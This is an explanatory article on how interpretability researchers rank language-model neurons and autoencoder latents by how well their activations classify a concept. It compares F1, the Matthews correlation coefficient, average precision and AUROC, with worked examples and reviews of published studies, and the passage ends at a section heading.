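# Ranking neurons by how well their activations classify a concept: F1, the Matthews correlation coefficient and precision-recall

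## How a neuron is scored as a classifier

Ranking neurons by classification score is a method in interpretability research, the field that studies what the internal parts of a neural network compute. A researcher chooses a concept, such as "this text is in French", collects text with and without it, and measures how well each neuron's output alone separates the two in a language model. The highest-scoring neurons become candidate concept neurons. The method takes little compute because the model processes the text only once, and the rest is counting and sorting. The scores come from older fields, including ecology and protein chemistry.

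### Activations and labels

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a transformer, the architecture of most current language models, each token has a list of numbers attached to it, the hidden state, which one layer after another updates. Every layer contains a feed-forward block (an MLP, for multi-layer perceptron). The block takes many different weighted sums of the hidden state and sends each sum through a fixed curve, the non-linearity. A neuron is one of these sums together with its curve:

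a = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state after a normalising step, w and b are the learned weights and bias, and σ is the non-linearity. The result, a, is the neuron's activation on that token. In many models σ is GELU, which leaves large positive sums almost unchanged and maps negative ones close to zero.

Each token yields one number per neuron, and models have many neurons. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied seven models from Pythia, a family published by the research group EleutherAI. The smallest has 12,288 neurons and the largest has 524,288.

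Papers differ in where they measure activation. Gurnee and colleagues measure it after GELU, while *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) ranks by the sum before the non-linearity, w · h + b. *Finding Experts in Transformer Models* (Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff, 2020) covers more units. It uses the outputs of four linear layers in every transformer block, including attention layers, for a total of 414,720 units in GPT-2 Large. Measuring before or after GELU gives the same order of tokens for strongly positive values. The order can differ among negative values, because GELU falls to about −0.17 and then rises back towards zero as its input becomes more negative.

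The labels apply either to single tokens or to whole passages, and Gurnee and colleagues use both kinds. In their grammar data, each token is labeled with its part of speech, so every token can be marked as a verb or not. In their language data, each of 28,084 passages from European Parliament proceedings is labeled with one of nine languages. They turned this nine-way label into nine yes-or-no labels, each with about 11% positives. Suau and colleagues built 1,641 concepts out of sentences. The positive sentences for a concept contain a keyword in one dictionary sense, such as "note" meaning a reminder. The negative sentences either lack the keyword or, in the harder version, contain it in a different sense, such as "note" in music. Each concept has between 100 and 1,000 sentences of each kind.

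### From activations to a ranked list

The researcher runs the model over the labelled text and records the activations in a table with one row per token and one column per neuron. If the labels apply to tokens, the table is ready for scoring. If they apply to passages, each neuron has many activations for each label, so the researcher must first pool them into a single number.

The choice of pooling method can change a neuron's rank. Suppose a neuron's activations on a five-token passage are 0, 1, 9, 0 and 0. Their mean is 2, their maximum is 9, and the value on the final token is 0. Gurnee and colleagues use the mean for their language data, Suau and colleagues use the maximum, and *Psychological Concept Neurons* uses the final token for its ranking. A neuron that responds to one informative word can therefore rank high under one method and low under another, even with the same model and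 text. Pooling also obscures what the neuron responds to. Gurnee and colleagues point out that an average over a French passage cannot distinguish a neuron for French nouns from one for French verbs, since nearly every French passage contains both.

An activation is a number and a label is a yes or a no, so comparing them requires a rule that converts one into the other. The simplest rule turns the neuron into a classifier with one input by fixing a threshold t and counting the neuron as firing when its activation a > t. Firing counts as a prediction that the concept is present, and not firing as a prediction that it is absent.

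Gurnee and colleagues also arrive at a threshold, by fitting a logistic regression to one neuron at a time. The regression turns c · a + d into a probability, where a is the activation and c and d are fitted constants. With the usual cut-off, it predicts the concept when that probability exceeds one half, which happens exactly when c · a + d > 0. This means a > −d/c when c is positive and a < −d/c when c is negative, so with a negative c a low activation signals the concept. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark on synthetic data, skips the fitting and counts a unit as firing whenever its activation is above zero.

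That benchmark and several recent papers score sparse autoencoder latents rather than neurons. A latent is a unit in an auxiliary network trained to express a layer's activations as a few active components. Latents are scored the same way as neurons.

The researcher counts how often each neuron's predictions agree and disagree with the labels, computes a score from the counts, and sorts the neurons by score. The number of scores can be very large. For example, the units and concepts that Suau and colleagues used for GPT-2 Large form about 680 million pairs.

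One can rank units for a given concept or concepts for a given unit. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) takes the first approach, matching each labelled attribute to the latent with the highest F1. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of protein language models, whose tokens are mostly amino acids, takes the second and assigns each neuron to the concept on which its AUROC is highest. Both approaches always return a best match, even if no neuron tracks the concept or the neuron tracks none of the listed concepts, so a match means little without its score.

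Last, the researcher rescores the top neurons on held-out text, because the best of half a million neurons will look good partly by luck. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) does this with sparse autoencoder latents. It tries every concept on every latent in the training set, keeps the best match, and reports only that latent's score for the same concept on the test set.

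### Scores at one threshold

Take 1,000 tokens, 50 of them French. A neuron fires on 40 of the French tokens and on 20 of the others. (The numbers are made up. Real French neurons exist, and Gurnee and colleagues describe one.) Prevalence, the share of positives, is 5%, and the counts fall into four cells that together make up the confusion matrix:

| | Neuron fires | Neuron does not fire | Total |
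| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| French | 40 true positives (TP) | 10 false negatives (FN) | 50 |
| Not French | 20 false positives (FP) | 930 true negatives (TN) | 950 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of firings that land on the concept, and recall is the share of the concept that the firings cover:

precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 40 / 60 = 0.67

recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 40 / 50 = 0.80

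Either number is easy to push up at the expense of the other. With a very high threshold, the neuron might fire on three tokens, all French, for a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.06. With a very low one it fires on everything, for a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.05. F1 combines the two in their harmonic mean, which stays close to the smaller of the pair:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 80 / 110 = 0.73

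F1 runs from 0 to 1. According to Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, the ecologists Dice and Sørensen each introduced the measure in 1948, and it has had its current name since 1992. People who work with images often prefer intersection over union (IoU), TP / (TP + FP + FN), which is 0.57 here. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) show in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so both measures rank neurons in the same order.

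The Matthews correlation coefficient uses all four cells:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

For the French neuron this is (40 × 930 − 20 × 10) / √(60 × 50 × 950 × 940), or 0.71. The formula looks arbitrary until one sees where it comes from. Write one column of ones and zeros for "neuron fires" and another for "token is French", and take the ordinary Pearson correlation between the two columns: the result is the MCC. In the example the neuron fires on 6% of tokens and 5% of tokens are French. If the two had nothing to do with each other, they would coincide on 0.3% of tokens, which is 3 out of 1,000. They coincide on 40. The correlation takes this excess of 37 tokens, as a share of all tokens, and divides it by the spread of the two columns:

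(0.040 − 0.003) / (√(0.06 × 0.94) × √(0.05 × 0.95)) = 0.71

A Matthews correlation coefficient of 1 means the neuron fires on every example of the concept and nowhere else, 0 means there is no linear association between its firing and the concept, and −1 means it fires on everything except the concept.

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is named after Matthews (1975), who in *Comparison of the predicted and observed secondary structure of T4 phage lysozyme* compared predictions of how one enzyme's chain folds with the structure found by X-ray crystallography. Predicting whether each amino acid lies in a helix is a yes-or-no problem, like using a neuron's firing to predict whether a token is French. Eleven predictions of the helices had correlations between 0.14 and 0.42. Statisticians had long known the quantity as the phi coefficient. According to Chicco and Jurman, it became a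 standard score in machine learning only in 2000, when Baldi and colleagues proposed it again. More recently, *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for recovering concepts from activations, scores each sparse autoencoder latent by its best MCC over nine thresholds.

Some neurons never fire on the labelled text, so their precision and MCC are both 0 / 0. Chicco and Jurman replace the empty cells with a tiny number and find that the MCC tends to 0 as that number shrinks. The F1 formulas in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* include a small constant in each denominator for a similar reason, so a latent that never fires gets an F1 of 0. A score of 0 is sensible because a neuron that never fires should not rank near the top.

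### Scores over every threshold

The four counts describe the French neuron at a single threshold, and all of them may change if the threshold changes. Two widely used scores don't require choosing a threshold, because they depend only on the order of the items when ranked by activation.

For average precision, sort the items from the highest activation to the lowest and let the threshold slide down the list. At each stop i there is a precision P and a recall R, and the points trace the precision-recall curve. Average precision adds up the precisions, each weighted by the rise in recall at that stop:

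AP = Σ (Rᵢ − Rᵢ₋₁) × Pᵢ

Recall rises only when the threshold passes a positive, so without ties the sum is the mean of the precisions at the positives. Suppose ranking five passages by a neuron's activation, highest first, gives French, French, other, French, other. The precisions at the three French passages are 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, so the average precision is 0.92. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, refers to the same idea, and many authors use the two terms interchangeably.

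AUROC is short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots recall against the share of negatives on which the neuron fires. One can compute the area without drawing the curve, by comparing every positive with every negative:

AUROC = (pairs in which the positive has the higher activation + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

The code in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* does this. Three French passages and two others make six pairs. Only one pair is in the wrong order, because the third French passage ranks below the first of the others, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. The 1,000-token example has 50 × 950 = 47,500 pairs. Neither score can be calculated from its four counts alone, because they don't include the order of the tokens within each cell.

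A neuron whose activations are unrelated to the concept has an expected AUROC of 0.5, but its average precision is near the concept's prevalence, which is about 0.05 for the French tokens. An average precision of 0.5 would therefore be a strong result for French.

Some neurons' activations fall when the concept appears. These neurons have an AUROC below 0.5 and a low average precision, so a plain ranking places them near the bottom even if they separate the classes perfectly. *Induction Meets Biology* checks the sign of a neuron's activations on the concept's tokens and uses 1 − AUROC when most of them are negative. This corrects the scores of many such neurons, but it can also lower a score that was already right. For example, if a neuron's activation is −0.1 on the concept and −1 elsewhere, it rises for the concept, but the rule would still flip its score. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*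 (2025), a study of multilingual models, replaces average precision with the correlation ratio, which measures how much of the variation in a neuron's activation the labels account for and can be high whether the activation rises or falls.

### Two traps of naming

Precision and recall swap values if the task is reversed. Everything above predicts the concept from the neuron. Oikarinen and colleagues predict the neuron's firing from the concept label, to measure how well somebody who knows only the concept could simulate the neuron. This turns false positives into false negatives and vice versa, so the French neuron, with a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 0.80, would have a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.67 in their tables. Its F1 and MCC would not change, since both formulas treat the two kinds of error alike.

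A common way to check an explanation of a neuron is to show people the inputs with the highest activations and ask whether the explanation fits them. This check measures precision when the neuron is the classifier, but because of the swap, Oikarinen and colleagues count it as recall. Their AUC and AUPRC also use the concept to predict the neuron's activation, and they call the versions defined here "Inverse AUC" and "Inverse AUPRC". Anyone using their results to rank neurons has to translate these terms first.

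The abbreviation MCC can also stand for the mean correlation coefficient, its usual meaning in causal representation learning, a field that tries to recover the hidden factors behind a dataset. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses it in this sense. To compute it, one finds the feature that correlates most strongly with each known factor, then averages these correlations over all the factors. The result is one number for a whole set of features, whereas a Matthews coefficient is computed for one neuron and one concept. The two are easy to confuse because they are mathematically related. Mueller and colleagues turn their labels into yes-or-no variables before computing the correlations, and if they also put a threshold on the activations, each correlation in their average would be a Matthews coefficient.

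### Three views of the ranking

Researchers disagree about which score to rank neurons by and how much weight to give a high rank. Some set a threshold and rank by F1 or MCC. Gurnee and colleagues, for example, rely mainly on F1 and report that MCC gives largely the same results. Others rank without a threshold, using AUROC or, like Suau and colleagues, average precision. Still others don't accept any such score as evidence of what a neuron means until someone has changed its activation and measured the effect on the output. Mueller and colleagues support this caution with features that scored well on correlational measures but often shifted several concepts at once when steered.

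## The case for ranking by F1 or MCC

Gurnee and colleagues made the fullest case for scoring neurons at a threshold in a 2023 study in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. It starts with a practical problem, which is that someone who wants to know how a model handles French has up to half a million neurons to search and time to study perhaps a dozen closely. If a single cut-off on one neuron's activation separates French from eight other languages on held-out text, the difference must already be present in the activation, because a cut-off can't add it. F1 and MCC measure how clean the separation is. Their scores mean the same thing in every layer and every model, so a researcher can rank neurons by them.

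### Sparse probing

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of the text from a network's internal activations. An ordinary probe on one layer of Pythia 6.9B, the largest model in the study, can use all 16,384 neurons in that layer. Gurnee and colleagues limited each probe to k neurons, with k ranging from 256 down to 1, and called this sparse probing. At k = 1 the probe is a single neuron with a cut-off, and sorting these probes by score ranks the neurons.

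They assembled more than 100 yes-or-no concepts in ten collections. Besides the parts of speech and the nine parliamentary languages, the collections cover grammatical relations, word forms such as tense, programming languages, LaTeX markup, surface properties such as capital letters, two-word compounds such as "blood pressure", facts about people, and the source of a document within the Pile, the public text collection used to train the Pythia models. Some concepts needed carefully chosen negative examples. Each compound has 2,000 passages that end in the full compound, 4,000 that end in its first word followed by a different word, and 4,000 that end in its second word preceded by a different word. A neuron that fires on every "pressure" therefore gets a poor score. For facts about people, the probes use only the activations on the surname, because a first name often reveals the person's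 sex.

The seven models range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They were all trained on the same text in the same order, so differences between them should come mostly from size.

For every combination of model, layer and concept, the procedure first filters the neurons. It takes each neuron's average activation on the positives, subtracts its average on the negatives, and keeps the 1,024 neurons with the largest difference. That is half of a layer in the smallest model and one-sixteenth of a layer in the largest. The filter saves computing time, because some of the later steps are slow. The formula in the appendix has no absolute-value bars around the difference. If the code does the same, a neuron whose activation drops when the concept appears would usually be removed before any probe could use it.

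The next step is to fit a logistic regression on the surviving neurons, using class weights that give the positives and negatives equal total weight even when positives are rare. Finally, the probe classifies held-out text, and the resulting counts determine its score.

The choice of selection method made little difference to F1. Gurnee and colleagues compared the plain difference of means with four more elaborate methods, one of which searches for a provably optimal subset. Averaged over models and concepts, with the best layer used each time, the single neuron with the largest difference of means reached an F1 of 0.832, and the elaborate methods scored between 0.818 and 0.832. The optimal search took 53 seconds per run, while the difference of means took 0.3 seconds. A randomly chosen neuron reached 0.573, so the 0.832 should be compared with that baseline rather than with zero. Adding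 seven more neurons by difference of means raised the average only to 0.890.

### Why one neuron is enough of a probe

A well-known weakness of probing is that a strong enough classifier can learn the concept by itself, in which case its success is no evidence about the network under study. Gurnee and colleagues give the extreme example of using GPT-3 as a probe on another model's token embeddings, the vectors that model starts with before any processing. Such a probe could detect almost any concept. Even a linear probe can have this problem. If a model has one direction for "red" and another for "triangle", a linear probe can add them and seem to find a "red triangle" concept that the model never formed.

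A one-neuron probe can only set a cut-off and choose which side of it counts as positive, so any separation it achieves was already present in the neuron's activations. This capacity argument is the main reason to read a high F1 as a fact about the neuron.

One of the study's failures shows why it helps to limit the number of neurons in a probe. Gurnee and colleagues looked for a neuron that detects falsehood, using true and false completions of factual statements. Probes with few neurons did badly, but accuracy rose with the number of neurons, k, and reached 90% in the best layer at about 1,024 neurons. Someone who had run only the large probe might have claimed to have found a representation of truth. They think the large probe instead picks up something like confusion at an unexpected completion. That is an interpretation, but without the small probes there would have been little reason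 to doubt the 90% figure.

Small probes also help with a problem that Antverg and Belinkov (2021) raised about earlier work in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*. Researchers would rank neurons, train a classifier on the top k, and judge the ranking by the classifier's accuracy, although a good classifier can be accurate even when the ranking is poor. A classifier that uses only one neuron can't compensate for a poor ranking in this way. For groups of a few neurons, Gurnee and colleagues rely on the optimal search, but this is less reassuring than it sounds because they stopped each search after a minute, and many searches reached that limit without a proof of optimality. The search is too slow for larger groups, so they use a faster method that doesn't provide such a proof.

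A high score might only mean that, with thousands of candidates, some neuron was bound to do well. Gurnee and colleagues partly addressed this concern in layers 1 to 4 of Pythia 1B. They multiplied the activations by a random matrix, which turns a layer's neurons into an equal number of random mixtures, and ran the same one-variable probes on the mixtures. The best 50 neurons detected compound words better than the best 50 mixtures. If the high scores came only from having so many candidates, the mixtures should have done as well. The test covered only compound words, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the task was easy.

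### Why F1 and not accuracy

Gurnee and colleagues made F1 their main score because the positive class matters more. Someone looking for a French neuron cares about the French tokens and the tokens on which the neuron fires. F1 ignores the huge number of remaining tokens, which aren't French and don't activate the neuron. Those tokens provide little evidence about the match, but they can push plain accuracy close to 100%.

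The authors found little difference between ranking by F1 and ranking by MCC, even though MCC counts true negatives and F1 ignores them. In *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) also found the two scores similar for German neurons. When negatives are plentiful, MCC is close to the geometric mean of precision and recall, while F1 is their harmonic mean, so the two should agree unless precision and recall are far apart. Both reports of agreement are footnotes that give no numbers, so they don't show how many neurons changed places.

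F1 has some support from outside this line of work. Oikarinen and colleagues put 18 metrics through two sanity tests, one for labels that miss part of a concept and one for labels that cover too much. Only five metrics passed both: F1, IoU, Pearson correlation, cosine similarity and AUPRC. This also gives some support to MCC, which is a special case of Pearson correlation, and to scores without a threshold, since AUPRC is one of them.

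F1 is also easy to adjust for someone who minds false alarms more than misses. The general form is

F_β = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

and a β below 1 gives precision more weight. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* recommends β = 0.5 for choosing latents that will work as a group, where the other members can make up for what one of them misses. For the made-up French neuron with precision 0.67 and recall 0.80, this lowers the score from 0.73 to 0.69.

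### The context neurons

The method's best-known finds are neurons that fire throughout a certain kind of text. Gurnee and colleagues looked for them because whether a passage is in French affects the prediction of nearly every word in it, so a model might well dedicate a neuron to that feature. They probed activations averaged over each passage for the passage's language, programming language or source in the Pile, and found neurons specific to French, Go code and US patent office documents. The appendix adds 21 more examples, with language neurons from Pythia 70M, code neurons from Pythia 1B and source neurons from Pythia 6.9B.

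The ranking only identified candidate neurons, so the authors next recorded each neuron's activation on every token. This shows whether a "French" neuron actually responds only to French nouns. They then compared the same token in different settings. For instance, many programming languages have the keyword "return", but neuron 3108 in layer 6 of Pythia 1B fires on it only when the surrounding code is Go. One function of such neurons may therefore be to distinguish identical tokens that mean different things. Setting the neurons to zero also made the models worse at predicting text of the matching kind but barely affected their predictions on other text.

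So in these cases, the high-scoring neurons held up under closer study. But the authors chose which neurons to show, and they don't report how many other high-scoring neurons failed the same examination.

### Precision and recall as a guide to scope

Many neurons score somewhere in the middle, and here the two halves of F1 become more useful than F1 itself. Take again 1,000 tokens of which 50 are French, and suppose that 12 of the French tokens are nouns and that 100 of the other tokens are Spanish or Italian. Three invented neurons would score as follows:

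| The neuron fires on | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 French tokens and 20 others | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| the 12 French nouns and nothing else | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| every French, Spanish and Italian token | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The noun neuron and the Romance-language neuron both get mediocre F1 scores for French, even though each fits its own concept perfectly. High precision with low recall suggests that the neuron's concept is narrower than the label. High recall with low precision suggests that the concept is broader, or that the neuron is polysemantic and fires for French and several unrelated things.

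Gurnee and colleagues describe an example of each kind in Pythia 6.9B. Their search for passive verbs found neuron 8915 in layer 8, which has high recall and low precision. It fires on every passive verb, but also on neighbouring prepositions and on past participles that modify a noun. It would fire on "written" and "by" in "the letter was written by her", and on "written" in "the letter written yesterday". Their search for verbs in general found neuron 7566 in layer 9, which has high precision and low recall. It fires on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive verbs, verbs used as adjectives or some past participles. Neither neuron matches a standard grammatical category, which Gurnee and colleagues take as a warning against assuming that a model sorts language the way people do.

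Comparing a neuron's precision and recall helps show where to look next, but not which explanation is right. All of the compound-word neurons in the study, including those for "social security", had higher recall than precision because they are polysemantic, and each also fires on many unrelated phrases. The probe may also contribute to the gap. Its class weights give rare positives extra influence, which moves the cut-off towards higher recall and lower precision, so a neuron can look broader than it would at another cut-off.

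Scope also affects comparisons between models. Gurnee and colleagues tracked the best neuron for each concept as the models grew. Programming languages and facts about people tended to become concentrated in fewer neurons, parts of speech and compound words hardly changed, and the smallest models did best on some of the simplest text features. This last result is plausibly because large models have enough neurons to make finer distinctions. Where a small model has one neuron for words in capitals, a large one might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and words capitalized for emphasis in online posts. Each of those would have lower recall for "all capitals", so the top F1 would fall even though the larger model represents capitals in more detail.

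### What the authors don't claim

Gurnee and colleagues stress that a high score doesn't show that a neuron is monosemantic, meaning that it fires for only one concept. They call this "extremely difficult to prove" even for the context neurons. One would first have to define the concept precisely. Their French neuron also fires on French names in English text, and many of the code neurons stop firing inside comments. Whether these are errors depends on definitions of French and code that no one has written down. One would then have to search billions of tokens for anything else that activates the neuron. A concept that occurs once in a million tokens will hardly ever appear in a random sample, so a neuron's response to it would hardly change the F1.

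Scores can also be misleading for common concepts. A search for neurons that respond to particular kinds of athlete found some that separated the names well, but their average activation on each token in the vocabulary showed that most of them fire on anything related to the sport. The ice hockey neuron was closer to a Canada neuron. A neuron for the titles of scientific papers had an F1 above 0.95, although titles accounted for less than half of its activations.

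The paper's general advice is to treat probing as a first step. Probing is fast and can reuse the same labelled dataset on any model, but it is sensitive to accidental patterns in the data and gives little insight into causes. It can also overlook neurons that matter, because the sparsest classifier leaves out a neuron that duplicates one it already includes.

### Later users of the method

Quirke and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the original study, used the same method later in 2023. They fitted a one-neuron probe to 16,000 activations from German and English text in Pythia 70M, tested it on another 4,000, and repeated this at checkpoints throughout the model's training. The best neuron, number 669 in layer 3, had an F1 of 0.9 by checkpoint 13 and 0.97 by checkpoint 30. Altogether, 229 neurons reached 0.85 at some point, but most of the early ones soon lost the ability. Because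 F1 has a fixed scale, they could track these changes across checkpoints.

One of the supervisors of the paper by Gurnee and colleagues later commented, under the forum post announcing it, that the results had largely "stood the test of time", while admitting to being biased. The models are now small and old, and even in 2023 Gurnee and colleagues noted that their largest was more than ten times smaller than the leading ones. The method is still used, mostly to evaluate sparse autoencoders. *AdaptiveK* (2025) trains probes on the one to five most relevant latents, again with parliamentary languages and GitHub code among the datasets, and tests them on 1,000 held-out examples. *MAxBench* uses MCC only to select the latents that rank highest for a concept such as animals or countries, then tests the selection by steering the model with them and checking whether the output turns to that concept.

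On its own, a best F1 of 0.6 might mean either that no single unit captures the concept or that the layer hardly contains it. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), which studies image models, separates the two cases by training a linear probe on all the activations and dividing the best latent's F1 by the probe's. A latent at 0.6 has captured nearly everything available if the probe scores 0.65, but misses much of the concept if the probe scores 0.95. The ratio covers only classes on which the probe scores above 0.6.

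These studies still use recall to judge how much of a concept a latent covers. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) looks for latents that represent the first letter of a token. In one type of sparse autoencoder, when fewer than about 50 latents are active at a time, the best candidates fire on only 9% to 70% of the tokens that start with the right letter, and the paper concludes that these autoencoders have no latent for the letter. Researchers also still study individual neurons, though not always with F1. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) lists neurons for its language task with an AUROC for each.

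## The case for scores that need no threshold

Computing F1 or MCC requires a cut-off that turns each activation into a yes or a no, so an activation barely above the cut-off counts the same as one far above it. Researchers who rank neurons by average precision or AUROC object to this loss of information. They also object to the cut-off itself, because neurons' usual activation ranges differ so much that no single value suits them all, and choosing one per neuron adds a fitting step. They instead score each neuron on how well its activations rank text labelled with the concept above other text.

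### Three neurons with the same F1

Take ten sentences, three of them about birds. Neuron A's activations, from highest to lowest, are 9, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the bird sentences are the ones at 9, 5 and 2. They sit at ranks 1, 3 and 6. At rank 1 the precision is 1/1, at rank 3 it is 2/3, and at rank 6 it is 3/6, so

AP = (1/1 + 2/3 + 3/6) / 3 = 0.72

Pairing each of the 3 bird sentences with each of the 7 non-bird sentences gives 21 pairs. AUROC is the fraction of these pairs in the right order. Four are in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 17/21, or 0.81.

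Now add two more neurons, B and C, and choose cut-offs so that each neuron fires on its top three sentences:

| Neuron | Ranks of the bird sentences | F1 | Average precision | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1, 3, 6 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| B | 1, 2, 4 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| C | 2, 3, 10 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.57 |

All three neurons have two true positives, one false positive and one false negative, so they have the same F1 and the same MCC. If each neuron gets its own best cut-off, B fires on four sentences and its F1 rises to 0.86. A and C stay tied at 0.67, although C's activation is lowest on one of the bird sentences.

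Average precision can be misleading on lists this short. A random ordering of ten sentences with three positives has an expected average precision of 0.45, well above the prevalence of 0.30. Neuron C's 0.49 is therefore close to chance.

### Expert units

Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff applied average precision to transformer neurons in 2020. Earlier work on image models had compared a unit's activation map with the outline of an object and scored the overlap by IoU. Text has no such outlines, and pooling reduces a neuron's response to a sentence to one number. Suau and colleagues used that number as a prediction score, treating each neuron as a ready-made classifier. They call a unit an expert unit if it classifies a concept with high enough average precision.

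Avoiding activation thresholds made particular sense because their units include both attention and feed-forward outputs, and an activation of zero doesn't mean the same thing in both. Scoring also needed little compute or storage. They estimated that running all 2.5 million sentences through BERT-Base, a small model, would take about six hours on one GPU, and the scores for every unit and concept in GPT-2 Large take up about 2.5 gigabytes.

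Average precision needs no threshold on a unit's activations, but counting the units that detect a concept requires a threshold on the score. In RoBERTa Large, which has 221,184 units by this count, the median word-sense concept has 7 units with an average precision of at least 0.95, and most concepts have fewer than 50. Nearly every word-sense concept has at least one unit above 0.90. These high scores may reflect the keyword rather than its sense, because the negative sentences for these concepts don't contain the keyword at all. A unit that simply responds to the word "note" would get a nearly perfect score. The harder concepts are a better test because their negative sentences use the same word in another sense. The best units' scores vary widely on these concepts, and with a threshold of 0.985, no model had a qualifying unit for more than 17 of the 297 concepts.

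The rankings can also be compared. Suau and colleagues took the top 1% of units for each concept and measured how much the sets overlap. For "chair" in the sense of furniture, the largest overlaps are with "table" (0.46) and "bed" (0.36). For "chair" in the sense of a professorship, the largest overlaps are with "fellow" and "director", apart from the contrast between the two senses of "chair". The units therefore seem to respond partly to meaning, not just spelling.

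The same paper also links experts to a model's general ability. The share of concepts with an expert correlates with scores on standard language benchmarks, with an average r² of 0.83, compared with 0.41 for model size. But only five models had the necessary benchmark results, and Suau and colleagues chose the minimum score for an expert by maximising this correlation. They checked that this minimum was stable across different subsets of the benchmarks, although that doesn't address the small number of models.

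The theory behind expert units comes from a rule for generating text about a given concept:

p(text | concept) ∝ p(concept | text) × p(text)

The first factor keeps the text on topic and the second keeps it fluent. In *Self-conditioning Pre-Trained Language Models*, Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2021) propose that a language model already contains the first factor, spread over certain units. They define expert units as those that contribute to it, and look for them by average precision. The ranking alone doesn't test this hypothesis, because a unit can predict the concept without contributing to the text the model writes.

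### Sixty sentences about personality

*Psychological Concept Neurons* uses the same score on a much smaller dataset, the 60 statements of the Big Five Inventory-2. This personality questionnaire has twelve statements for each of five traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, negative emotionality and open-mindedness. For each trait, its twelve statements are the positives and the other 48 are the negatives. The study compares several instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families and does its detailed neuron analysis on Llama 3 8B.

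The number of neurons the study keeps depends on the purpose. It uses the top 1,000 per trait, out of about 459,000 feed-forward neurons in the whole model, to map where they lie, the top 10% to measure overlap between traits, and the top 30% for steering experiments. The top 1,000 cluster in layers 6 to 11 and 16 to 19. Agreeableness neurons are already common in the earliest layers, while those for negative emotionality and open-mindedness mostly appear later.

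The paper doesn't report the average precision of the neurons it kept. A fixed quota selects the highest-ranked neurons even if they all classify the concept poorly. On 60 statements with twelve positives, a random ordering has an average precision of about 0.25, and the top 30% of a model's neurons could include many that score only slightly higher. A neuron's rank therefore has no clear meaning without its score.

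The top neurons for any two traits overlap far less than random sets would, which the study takes as a sign that the traits have mostly separate neurons. Some of that separation comes from the scoring, because the positives for one trait are negatives for the other four. A neuron that ranks extraversion statements at the top must therefore rank agreeableness statements lower. The study acknowledges part of this, noting that its procedure was designed to find neurons that distinguish one trait from all the others, not neurons that serve two.

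The prompt may also affect the ranking. The study puts each statement inside an instruction to answer with one of the five trait names and reads activations at the last token, just before the model answers. A high-ranking neuron could therefore be tracking the coming answer more than the content of the statement.

### AUROC: from the neuron to the concept

AUROC ranking has a longer record in image models. Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023) introduced INVERT, a method that searches for the concept a neuron detects best, in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*. INVERT computes the share of correctly ordered pairs for each candidate concept and keeps the concept with the highest share. The candidates are the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard image collection, and 473 broader categories such as "truck". The method can also combine candidates with AND, OR and NOT. It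 needs labels but no object outlines. *CoSy* (2024), a later paper on evaluating neuron explanations, counts the need for labels as a limitation because some rival methods work without them.

A useful feature of AUROC is its built-in significance test. The score is a rescaled version of the Mann–Whitney statistic, which tests whether one group tends to have higher values than another. For one neuron in a vision transformer, Bykov and colleagues report a p-value of 0.35 for a deliberately poor label and p-values below 0.005 for all the labels that INVERT chose. But even a weak classifier can pass the test. With 50 positive images among 50,000, an AUROC of about 0.58 is already significant at the 5% level. The test also assumes that the concept was chosen in advance, whereas INVERT picks the best of well over a thousand concepts.

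Bykov and colleagues also tested the method on neurons whose correct label is known. Each output neuron of an image classifier stands for one class, which a good method should recover. In three ImageNet classifiers, INVERT recovered the class for 73% to 87% of the output neurons, while Network Dissection, the older method based on IoU, did so for about 19%. The methods were close on two models trained to outline objects, where the data include the outlines that Network Dissection was designed to use. INVERT scored 99% and Network Dissection 95% on one model, and both scored 95% on the other. The large gap on ImageNet may therefore be due as much to the lack of outlines as to the change of score.

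Bykov and colleagues found that the highest AUROC scores tend to go to narrow, rare concepts. For example, the best three-part label for neuron 88 in one layer of ResNet18, a small image classifier, is "recreational vehicle or trailer truck or garbage truck". It has an AUROC of 0.96 but fits only 0.3% of the images. When they required the label to cover at least 1% of the images, the best was a broad one about public transport and motor vehicles other than cars, and the AUROC fell to 0.82.

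A neuron with an AUROC of 0.96 on a rare concept can still be a poor detector. That score means that a positive image outranks 96% of the negatives on average. With about 50,000 negatives and only 150 or so positives, about 2,000 negatives rank above a typical positive. Average precision would reveal this because it depends on how many negatives are mixed in near the top of the ranking.

### Repeats in proteins

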